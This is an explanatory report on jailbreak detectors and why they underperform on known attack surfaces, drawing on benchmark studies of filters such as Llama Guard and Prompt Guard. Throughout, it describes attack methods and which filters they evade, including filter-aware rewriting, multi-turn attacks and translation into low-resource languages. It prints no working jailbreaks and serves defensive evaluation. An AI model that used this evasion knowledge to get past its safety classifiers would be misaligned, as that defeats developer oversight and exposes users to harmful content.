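# Why jailbreak detectors lose effectiveness on attack surfaces that defenders already know

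## What jailbreak detectors do and when an attack surface counts as known

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer's rules forbid. Refusal training does not stop every jailbreak, so many developers add a jailbreak detector, a separate classifier that scores a prompt, a response or the model's internal activity as jailbreak or benign.

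This report examines the claim that jailbreak detectors become less effective on attack surfaces that defenders already know. An attack surface is either an input channel that an attacker can use, such as the documents a chatbot reads, or a general kind of manipulation that the model is vulnerable to, such as role-play. A surface is known once defenders have examples of it and have tuned a detector or the model against it. The claim is surprising because we would expect a filter to do best on the material it was tuned on, and detectors often do well on exact copies of public attacks. For the claim to be true, either something must change after the tuning, or the tuning must cover less of the surface than the word "known" suggests.

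### From prompt to decision

Most jailbreaks in circulation have two parts. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) calls the reusable part that defeats the safeguards the "exploit" and the harmful request it carries the "payload". A jailbreak is universal if its exploit works with any payload. People can share and reuse universal jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in real use so far are of this kind. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) similarly separates attack mechanisms from hazards, because one mechanism can be used for every hazard. A detector can therefore give a high score because the payload is alarming or because the exploit resembles its training examples.

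A developer can attach a detector before, during or after the model's processing (Wang, Ji and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). A detector on the prompt can stop an attack before the model processes it, but it can use only the attacker's wording. A detector on the model's internal activations (the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text) may pick up harmful intent that the wording hides, though it needs access to the model's internals. A detector on the response checks what the model wrote, and can also flag harmful answers that no jailbreak caused. Companies use more than one of these. *Explained*, a November 2026 news article by Kumari, reports that Anthropic's classifiers examine both prompts and responses, and that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor internal signals and can interrupt an answer midway.

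In any of these arrangements, the attacker must get the exchange past the detector and get the model to produce the harmful content. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if both happen.

The detector gives each prompt a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer scores a set of benign prompts, picks a false-alarm budget, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the benign prompts scores above it. With 200 benign prompts and a 5% budget, ten score above the threshold. This step uses no attack examples. Once the threshold is set, the share of benign prompts that the detector flags is its false-positive rate (FPR), and the share of jailbreaks that it flags is its true-positive rate (TPR).

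Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. Anthropic says it accepted this tradeoff for its model Claude Fable 5 when it widened what it calls the "safety margin" of its cybersecurity classifiers. The classifiers would block more harmless requests, but the company could be more confident that they would catch harmful ones.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. A filter can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing. Suppose that every attack in some group scores above 93% of benign prompts and below the other 7%. The AUROC is 0.93, but a threshold set for a 5% FPR sits above all of the attacks, so the TPR is zero. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar result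 when they ran an activation-based detector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against published prompts that carry an optimised suffix. The AUROC was 0.918, but the TPR at a 5% FPR was 0.2%.

### Surface, family and variant

Calling an attack surface "known" can hide differences within it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on separating what a prompt asks for from how it is framed, takes a harmless request for advice on how to stop people pirating one's creative work and puts it in two fictional settings. The model plays a consultant on a film script in one and a content creator in a documentary drama in the other.

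In this example, the attack surface is role-play. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks made by the same method, in this case a template that gives the model a persona and leaves a slot for the request. The film and documentary wordings are variants, or particular forms, of that family. Either one becomes a jailbreak attempt when the slot contains a forbidden payload.

Suppose a defender has collected a thousand film-consultant prompts and tuned a detector on them. The surface and the family are now known, but the documentary variant is not. Whether the detector flags it depends on which regularity in the examples determines the score: the persona device, the kind of request, or just words like "script" and "movie".

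Real attack surfaces allow far more variation than this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from papers, code repositories and online communities. These gave more than 10^8 valid combinations, with at most one encoding or similar transformation in each. The researchers expected verbatim public prompts to work poorly because providers patch attacks that circulate widely, so in most cases they rebuilt the published mechanism in new wording. The test therefore mostly used new variants of known attack surfaces.

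In the July 2026 results, 385 of 500 combinations chosen by experts were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, and 231 were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five risk domains. None of the 500 combinations, and none of 1,000 random ones, was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures describe whole systems, including both refusal training and filters, so they don't give a TPR for any detector. Still, they show that some defences carry over to rewordings of a known attack, which counts against any simple version of the claim that detectors lose effectiveness on known attack surfaces.

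A new attack can also be harder to recognise as new when it is close to known ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a way of telling when prompts come from an attack method outside the defender's collection. Across eleven held-out methods, the ones nearest to a known method were the hardest to recognise as new, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection. A detector might still flag such prompts as jailbreaks, even if nobody realises that they come from a new method.

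### What "less effective" can mean

In the plainest sense, a detector loses effectiveness when its true positive rate (TPR) across all jailbreak attempts falls. This is also the easiest sense to measure, by running a labelled set of jailbreaks through the detector and counting how many it flags.

A defender may care more about the TPR on attempts that would have succeeded against the model than about the TPR on all attempts. Piet and colleagues require their detector to block every successful jailbreak but let it label a failed one either way, since the model has already refused it. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose that, of 1,000 attempts on one surface, 900 copy an old exploit that the model now refuses and 100 use a new variant that works. If the detector catches all 900 copies and 40 of the new attempts, its TPR is 94% on all attempts but 40% on those that would have succeeded.

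Something similar may explain a result in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which tested a monitor designed for decomposition attacks on attacks of that family. These attacks split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The monitor flagged 12.11% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, whereas its defence rate on an earlier benchmark was 93%. The two results use different data and measures, so the gap does not show a decline over time.

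The gap between the two rates can also disappear or reverse. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and found that missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that some advanced jailbreaks evade filters but become less effective in the process, in which case a low TPR overstates the harm.

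Whether an attack would have succeeded is hard to determine. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks written in low-resource languages, which have little training text. The mean success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model as judge. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore treat their true positive rates (TPRs) as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about harm prevented.

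The remaining meaning is a lower share of true alarms among all alarms. This one depends on how common attacks are, which neither TPR nor FPR reflects. If b is the fraction of prompts that are jailbreaks, then

share of true alarms = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 of them jailbreaks. A detector with a 95% TPR and a 1% FPR flags 950 of the jailbreaks and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so only 8.7% of its alarms are true. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises that share to 49%. If most attackers then abandon the attack and only 100 jailbreaks remain, the share falls back to 8.7% even though the detector hasn't changed.

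| Jailbreaks per million prompts | TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |

Computer security has long faced the problem that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate (FPR) can make most alarms false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 0.1%, only around 2% are real, and Axelsson argued that nobody would bother to respond to them. Piet and colleagues, who also expect benign prompts to far outnumber jailbreaks,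 test their detector at an FPR of 0.1%.

A fall of this kind can be good news, since it may mean that attackers have given up. It can also lead to a lower TPR, because an operator who tires of false alarms on a rarely attacked surface may raise the threshold, and the detector will then tend to catch fewer of the remaining attacks.

### The argument in premises

Piet and colleagues come nearest to stating the claim. They write that providers train their models on existing jailbreaks, that successful jailbreaks have evolved as a result, and that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective. A fuller version draws on findings from several groups and belongs to none of them:

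1. Detectors learn from collected examples of attacks.
2. The examples stand for a surface imperfectly.
3. Attackers and developers react to what has become known.
4. So the detector's catch rate on that surface falls.

Most jailbreak detectors depend on attack examples, but not all do. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, needs none. For the other detectors, this dependence can be tested directly by changing only the examples and checking whether the true positive rate (TPR) on a given attack family changes.

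The second premise matters much more. *DoubtProbe* (2026) warns, but does not measure, that detectors fitted to curated attack data may lag behind new prompt patterns or overfit to particular artifacts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on plain harmful and benign prompts flagged 100% of benign prompts when they were wrapped in a jailbreak template. Even if one considers such a template suspicious whatever it contains, the result shows that the detector's score follows the template, so it gives little assurance about a harmful request in some other wrapping. A proper test needs to include both reworded versions of known attacks and harmless requests written to look like known attacks.

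The evidence for the third premise is better on developers than on attackers. *Jailbroken* (2023) found that every role-play attack it tried failed on Claude v1.3, which its developer had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. The paper still judged such targeted training insufficient. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods against 12 models and found that success rates are generally lower on newer models. Some of that resistance may be shallow. Maple and colleagues suspect that certain models refuse because of a jailbreak's form rather than the harmful request it contains.

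Attackers' incentives are the main reason to expect them to change their jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak lowers its value, because use makes a patch more likely. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector. But attackers can also change their prompts without knowing that a detector exists, because the old ones no longer work on the model. Either way, this causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it receives. If the difference grows over time, it is called drift. Testing whether attackers change their jailbreaks in these ways requires dated traffic from before and after a patch or a new detector, with enough labels to tell one variant from another.

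Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. Attackers who leave the surface altogether may change only the share of alarms that are true, not the TPR on that surface. If novices keep pasting old exploits that the model now refuses, the TPR on all attempts can stay high while the TPR on successful ones falls sharply. For the catch rate to fall, attempts have to move into the part of the surface where examples are few, and do so faster than the defender retrains. Retraining can be quick, as when Piet and colleagues updated their detector every week through self-training, using labels the detector had assigned itself.

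The cleanest test would freeze a detector, hold its false positive rate constant, and track its true positive rate over many months on one known attack surface and, for comparison, on one that nobody had tuned against. Piet and colleagues did part of this and found that a fixed detector missed more jailbreaks as 2023 went on. But they treated human-written universal jailbreaks as a single group and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

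## How well detectors catch jailbreaks that are already public

Existing filters catch most published jailbreaks, which is the best evidence against the claim that detectors lose effectiveness on known attack surfaces. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (preprint December 2025, Findings of ACL 2026) tested six filters on ten published attacks. The researchers took 417 harmful requests in ten categories from existing benchmarks, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and used the attacks to turn the harmful ones into jailbreaks against seven models. A jailbreak passed a filter only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the model's response.

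### Six filters and ten attacks

Of the six filters, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard sort text by type of harm. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, and InjecGuard look for signs of an attack. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant answer and examines the gradients this produces in a model. The sixth is o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, which the researchers used without training it for the task.

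The table gives results for four of the attacks against GPT-4o. In TAP, one model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. DrAttack splits the request into parts, CodeChameleon disguises it as a coding task, and Crescendo builds up to it over several turns. The first two columns of figures come from a separate test on requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmless requests flagged (FPR) | Plain harmful requests flagged | TAP | DrAttack | CodeChameleon | Crescendo |
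|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 59% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 72% | 83% | 87% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 37% | 54% | 100% | 52% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 79% | 10% | 0% | 97% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

o3 had the strongest results. Across all seven models, no attack got more than 9% of its prompts past it. But o3 is slow and expensive for a filter, at about seven seconds and one cent per sample, and it flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Because nobody had tuned it against these attacks for the test, its success is also weak evidence about whether the benefits of tuning last.

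Llama Guard takes far less compute to run and still caught between 72% and 96% of these four attacks. On CodeChameleon, checking the response as well as the prompt helped. Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the prompts, where the payload is disguised, but 85% of the responses, where the model has written out the harmful content. GradSafe, which checks only prompts, flagged 97% of plain harmful requests but none of the CodeChameleon ones.

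The FPRs are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because every harmless request shares its topic with a harmful one. One wrongly flagged request was for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. The rates are also not very precise, since a chart in the same paper, apparently of the same test, implies an FPR of about 2% for GradSafe rather than 12%.

The results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, fit the tradeoff mentioned earlier, in which attacks that evade filters lose some of their effect on the model. Adaptive, an attack based on random search, succeeded 99% of the time without a filter, but on average only 4% of its prompts passed a filter. CodeChameleon and DrAttack had an average pass rate of 31% but succeeded only 42% and 67% of the time, respectively. The tradeoff isn't a general rule, though. Against GPT-4o, CodeChameleon succeeded much more often than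 TAP (71% against 41%) and passed the filters about as often.

Detection also looks weaker once the attacker takes the filter into account. In a preliminary test on Mistral-7B, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter and 28.4% of the time with OpenAI's moderation filter. A filter-aware version of TAP succeeded 88.3% of the time, and needed 3.4 rounds of rewriting on average instead of 2.0. The test covered one attack and one of the less sensitive filters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other attacks or filters.

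### Why "at least one filter" is a weak guarantee

The paper's main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack it tested. Prompt Guard flagged everything in this test, which is enough on its own to make the finding true. The finding still holds without Prompt Guard, but it then depends mostly on o3's results.

There is also the problem of choosing the filter. Anyone reading the table can see that InjecGuard is good for CodeChameleon and GradSafe is good for Crescendo, but a service has to decide before it knows which attack is coming. It could run all the filters and block a prompt if any of them raises an alarm. Then the false alarms add up. If n filters each have a false-positive rate f and their errors are independent, a harmless prompt gets through only when all n filters pass it, so

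combined FPR = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If five filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. On a million harmless prompts, the service would wrongly block about 49,000, compared with 10,000 for a single filter. To keep the combined rate at 1%, it would have to lower each filter's false positive rate to about 0.2%, and would usually catch fewer jailbreaks.

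The errors of real filters are unlikely to be independent. The five filters in the table other than Prompt Guard have FPRs of 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14%. If their errors were independent, their combined FPR would be about 36%. It could be as low as 14%, if the other four flagged only harmless requests that o3, the filter with the 14% FPR, also flagged, or as high as 43%, if no two filters flagged the same harmless request. Overlap reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the catch rate because filters with the same weaknesses miss the same jailbreaks.

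### Attacks built from a seed

Some published attacks are easy to catch because their prompts are very similar. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then repeated the tests with eight defences, most of them detectors. Several of the attacks automatically modify a seed, which is a human-written jailbreak. The most successful of these was LAA, which the content-filter paper calls Adaptive. Prompt Guard reduced LAA's average success rate from 87% to 0%, and reduced the rates of the other seeded attacks to 1% or less.

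Prompt length may help explain this. The forbidden questions averaged about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the prompts from each seeded attack averaged more than 300. Most of the input is therefore the recycled exploit, and the detector can flag the prompt whatever question it contains.

PAIR and TAP use a language model to write varied prompts in natural language, so they don't need a seed. Prompt Guard only reduced PAIR's success rate from 64% to 56% and TAP's from 65% to 59%. Even with all eight defences together, PAIR succeeded 16% of the time, TAP 19% and DrAttack 36%.

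These remaining successes may be less serious than they look. The models answered 42% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, mostly in milder categories such as political campaigning, and a mild question in ordinary language contains little for a harmful-content filter to flag. Chu and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the defences, but Prompt Guard can't have stopped the seeded attacks just by flagging nearly everything, because it let through 90% of TAP prompts.

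This suggests that knowing an attack family helps defenders more with some families than with others. Automatic edits to a seed tend to leave most of it intact, so a defender who has seen a few variants has a good idea of what the rest look like. A defender can know TAP completely, run it thousands of times and train on the output, and the next prompt may still not look much like the earlier ones. If detectors do lose effectiveness on known attack surfaces, we should expect them to lose it first on families like TAP. Detectors can still catch such prompts, which usually contain the request in some readable form. That is presumably how o3 caught 98% of the TAP prompts written for GPT-4o.

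### The same filter on different attacks

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups on nine attacks, counting some guardrails' use on prompts and on responses as separate set-ups. The results vary so much between attacks that an average isn't very informative. The table shows how often three of the guardrails flagged prompts aimed at Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GuardReasoner reasons step by step before giving a verdict.

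| Attack | Type | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | hand-written | 100% | 44% | 99% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | edits of hand-written templates | 100% | 32% | 98% |
| GCG | optimised suffix | 92% | 61% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | optimised from a seed | 58% | 52% | 99% |
| TAP | rewriting by a model | 6% | 54% | 93% |
| DrAttack | splitting the request | 6% | 16% | 64% |
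| MultiJail | translation into Bengali | 0% | 5% | 65% |
| ActorAttack | multi-turn | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |
| X-Teaming | multi-turn, adaptive | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Prompt Guard's results mostly fit the explanation about seeds. It caught every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, which keeps changing its prompts in response to the target model but starts from templates that people wrote. It caught none of the Bengali prompts, which come from a fixed public dataset. AutoDAN is harder to explain because it also starts from a seed, yet 42% of its prompts got past Prompt Guard here, whereas Chu and colleagues found that none did.

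A low catch rate matters less when the attack rarely works anyway. The Bengali prompts succeeded against Llama-3 only 4.4% of the time without any guardrail. X-Teaming is a much bigger problem. It succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail, and only two of the 13 set-ups brought that below 90%. X-Teaming still succeeded 64% of the time against the better of the two, GradientCuff, and GradientCuff lost this advantage on the weaker model Vicuna-13B.

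Crescendo is a multi-turn attack too, and Llama Guard caught 96% of Crescendo attacks in the content-filter paper. The paper attributes this to the final harmful answer remaining detectable, but its own results suggest otherwise for GPT-4o, where Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs and only 11% of the outputs. A defender who lists "multi-turn attacks" as a known surface could mean a family that the filter nearly always catches or one that it nearly always misses.

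Results also differ across studies of the same filter and the same attack. Llama Guard flagged between 63% and 87% of TAP prompts in the content-filter paper, depending on the target model. Wang and colleagues got 54% on Llama-3 and 25% on Vicuna-13B, and Chu and colleagues got about a third on average. Some variation is natural, since TAP writes new prompts on every run and the three groups started from different harmful requests.

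The disagreement over Prompt Guard is too large for that. It flagged 100% of TAP prompts against GPT-4o in one paper and 6% in the table above. It also flagged every harmless request in the content-filter paper, while none of Wang and colleagues' guardrails flagged more than 22.1% of the harmless prompts in either of their two test sets. The results may differ because Prompt Guard has three labels (benign, injection and jailbreak) and some researchers counted "injection" as an alarm while others didn't. If so, whether Prompt Guard catches TAP depends on a setting that a reader could easily overlook.

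### Fixed prompts, curated requests and a single point in time

For most of the attacks in these studies, the researchers took prompts from a fixed collection or generated them to defeat the model, without adapting them to the filter, and then measured how many the filter flagged. This is a fair test of protection against people who copy public jailbreaks or run public attack code. Among these results, only the small TAP experiment directly compares the same attack with and without knowledge of the filter, and the filter lost most of its benefit when the attack used that knowledge.

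The harmless prompts are not a sample of what users send either. The content-filter paper matched them to harmful topics. Wang and colleagues used ordinary instructions from one benchmark and prompts that only seem toxic from another. The sets are also too small to measure the low error rates that a large service might need. With 417 harmless requests, one false alarm gives an FPR of 0.24%, so the test can't distinguish a filter at 0.1% from one at 0.2%. Most of the filters in the first table had an FPR of 5% or more, and catch rates on public attacks can be far lower at thresholds that allow fewer false alarms.

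It's also unclear how many of these public attacks the filters' developers used for tuning. If a developer did train on them, that training may have inflated the filter's benchmark scores. If not, a missed attack isn't evidence that a tuned detector has become less effective.

The main limitation of these results is that they measure the filters at only one point in time. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks every two weeks for seven months in 2024, but on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than on the detectors. After an update to GPT-3.5 that February, the hand-written attacks largely stopped working, while the success rates of PAIR, TAP and the seeded attack GPTFuzz remained fairly stable. Prompt Guard catches nearly all hand-written and GPTFuzz prompts, but few PAIR or TAP prompts. A model update like this could therefore lower a detector's catch rate on successful jailbreaks even if its catch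 rate on each attack family stayed the same.

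## Detectors that learn the training set instead of the attack

A detector that has learned to recognise its training data rather than the attack can do badly on a known attack surface even if attackers, developers and the protected model all stay the same. Its benchmark scores are then too high, so its lower catch rate in use looks like a decline even though the detector was never that good.

### How a detector learns a shortcut

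Most attack examples come from a few public datasets, each with its own format. One may contain emails with subject lines, another long role-play prompts, and another one-sentence requests. Many datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts.

Suppose a defender trains a detector on 10,000 ordinary office emails and 10,000 role-play jailbreaks, holding back a tenth of each dataset for testing. Training favours any feature that separates the two datasets, and the presence of a subject line does so perfectly, even though it has nothing to do with whether a prompt is an attack. Because the test prompts come from the same datasets, checking for a subject line works on them too, and the detector scores close to 100%.

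In use, the detector misses a role-play jailbreak formatted as an email and flags a harmless request for a role-play story. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that predicts the right label in its training data but not elsewhere. The defender has thousands of role-play jailbreaks and would reasonably call that attack surface known, but the detector has learned almost nothing about it.

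### Leaving out a whole dataset

Ordinary cross-validation can't reveal a shortcut like this. It mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture into, say, five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. For almost every test prompt, the training data therefore includes other prompts from the same dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every dataset.

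Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. For testing, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only benign prompts and six with both.

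The detectors were linear probes, which score a prompt by taking a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The chance that the probe scores a random benign prompt higher than a random attack therefore rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by 8.4 percentage points on this model, 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

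Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. The leave-one-dataset-out AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. That would lower the pooled figure even if each probe ranked the prompts in its own test dataset well. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC within individual datasets was as low as 0.655.

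The drop varied widely between datasets. The table shows four datasets, again for Llama-3.1-8B. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the drops are approximate.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% |
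| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | ordinary emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | attempts to manipulate the context, 70% benign | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron contains no attacks, so its drop in accuracy reflects a rise in the false positive rate from 0.8% to 17.4%. With Enron left out, most of the remaining training emails contain attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate the email format itself with attacks.

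Mosscap is the only dataset devoted to password extraction, so leaving it out makes the attack surface itself unfamiliar. Jayavibhav is more relevant to the claim about known surfaces. When Fomin left it out, accuracy fell by 25 points even though the training data still had several other datasets with jailbreaks and instruction overrides. The results for plain harmful requests are similar. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of such requests, although some of HarmBench's come with extra context. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when trained on HarmBench and the other datasets, but only 42.8% of HarmBench when trained on AdvBench and the others.

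Single-class datasets make shortcuts easy, but they don't explain the whole gap. Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts, and accuracy still fell by 12.5 points. A detector can't get the label right just by recognising one of these datasets, but the attacks and benign prompts inside it may still differ in style, for instance if they come from different sources.

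The datasets may also define attacks differently. One of the two jailbreak datasets is published under the name "prompt_injections", and one of the mixed datasets includes prompts about political bias among its attacks. If two datasets would label the same prompt differently, no detector can match both, and some of the drop comes from inconsistent labeling. Fomin doesn't estimate how much.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a larger gap in separate experiments. Probes were more than 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. For some combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was close to zero, far worse than guessing. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than what makes a request harmful.

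Near-duplicates can also inflate a benchmark score. If a dataset contains five rewordings of one jailbreak, a random split will probably put some in the training set and some in the test set. *Gate AI* (2026), which describes an evaluation on 16 public benchmarks, therefore adds a check that keeps near-duplicates on the same side of the split. It also uses leave-one-dataset-out testing, because the remaining examples from a dataset can still share a format.

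### How much other examples of the same attack help

Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. Comparing the results with those from leaving out a single dataset shows how much a detector gains from other examples of the same attack surface.

| Category | Accuracy with only the test dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
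| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Having the other dataset in training helped a lot for plain harmful requests but added only one point for jailbreaks. Some of the mixed datasets that stayed in training also contain jailbreaks, so the surface wasn't completely unknown in either case. Still, a defender who added one of these jailbreak datasets to the rest would have gained almost nothing on the other.

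Training on more injection datasets can even lower a detector's accuracy on a new one. LLMail is a dataset of injections in the body of an email. The probe's accuracy on it was 9.9 points higher when Fomin removed all three injection datasets from the training data than when Fomin removed only LLMail. Many of the injections in the other two datasets are in tool outputs, code or tables, and the probe may have learned features of those settings that were misleading for LLMail.

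These results are good evidence that examples represent an attack surface imperfectly. They don't measure change over time, so they can't show that a detector's catch rate falls.

### Guardrails that companies have released

Fomin ran several existing guardrails on the same data, including Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard 2, and Llama-3.1-8B instructed to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. The last column shows results for Fomin's own probe at a threshold of 0.9, with each test dataset left out of training.

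| Category | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injections through an agent's tools | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Extraction of hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
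| Mixed datasets | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 74.9% |
| Benign prompts flagged (FPR) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught just under half of the jailbreaks, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that a Prompt Guard model caught every jailbreak in a set collected online. The two tests may have used different versions, but "hand-written jailbreaks" can also mean very different prompts in different datasets. Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. This fits its purpose, since it sorts text by type of harm and a jailbreak often disguises the harm.

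How the probe compares with the guardrails depends on the FPR, although the probe looks better on several rows. With its threshold set to match Prompt Guard 2's FPR of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks, less than half of Prompt Guard 2's share. At Llama Guard 3's FPR of 3.0%, it caught 55.6%, nearly twice Llama Guard 3's share. Some of these public datasets may also have been in the guardrails' training data, whereas Fomin never trained the probe on the dataset used to test it.

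Two other detectors, from ProtectAI and Deepset, are more informative because their developers fine-tuned them specifically to catch prompt injections. ProtectAI's caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks but only 8% of the indirect prompt injections. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts. Both were trained on plenty of injection examples, but neither is much use against injections hidden in emails and documents. Fomin's test doesn't cover the training data, so we can't tell whether shortcuts are responsible.

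### Finding the shortcuts inside a probe

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see which features a probe relies on. This second network turns a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as email formatting or role-play. A probe on these features gives each one a weight, and features with positive weights make the probe more likely to flag the prompt.

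Fomin then measured how much each weight depends on a single dataset. If w is a feature's weight with all datasets in training, and w(−i) is its weight with dataset i removed, then

retention = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.80 in the full probe. Removing a single dataset usually leaves the weight close to 0.80, but removing one particular dataset reduces it to 0.04. The feature's retention is its lowest weight divided by its full weight, 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, so nearly all of its weight came from that dataset. If the lowest weight had been 0.72, the retention would have been 0.90, and the feature would probably reflect something that several datasets share.

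Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Some of the shortcuts would be hard to spot without this measure. Of the 14 on Llama, eight were active about as often on benign prompts as on attacks, so a defender might already have suspected them. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks and looked like real signs of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset.

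The prompts contained plenty of dataset-specific cues that a probe could exploit. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

### Why removing the shortcuts doesn't help

Fomin deleted all 14 shortcut features on Llama, and the AUROC changed by 0.1 points. If shortcuts were the main cause of the gap, we would expect deleting them to improve detection on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

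The result doesn't rule out the shortcuts either. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and many of them can carry the same information. If one feature tracks subject lines, others may track greetings, signatures or the length of a typical email, and the probe can rely on those instead. The appendix also gives the change in AUROC as an average over the mixed datasets, although the main text describes it as the pooled figure. Most of the shortcuts came from single-class datasets, so that average could miss some of their effect.

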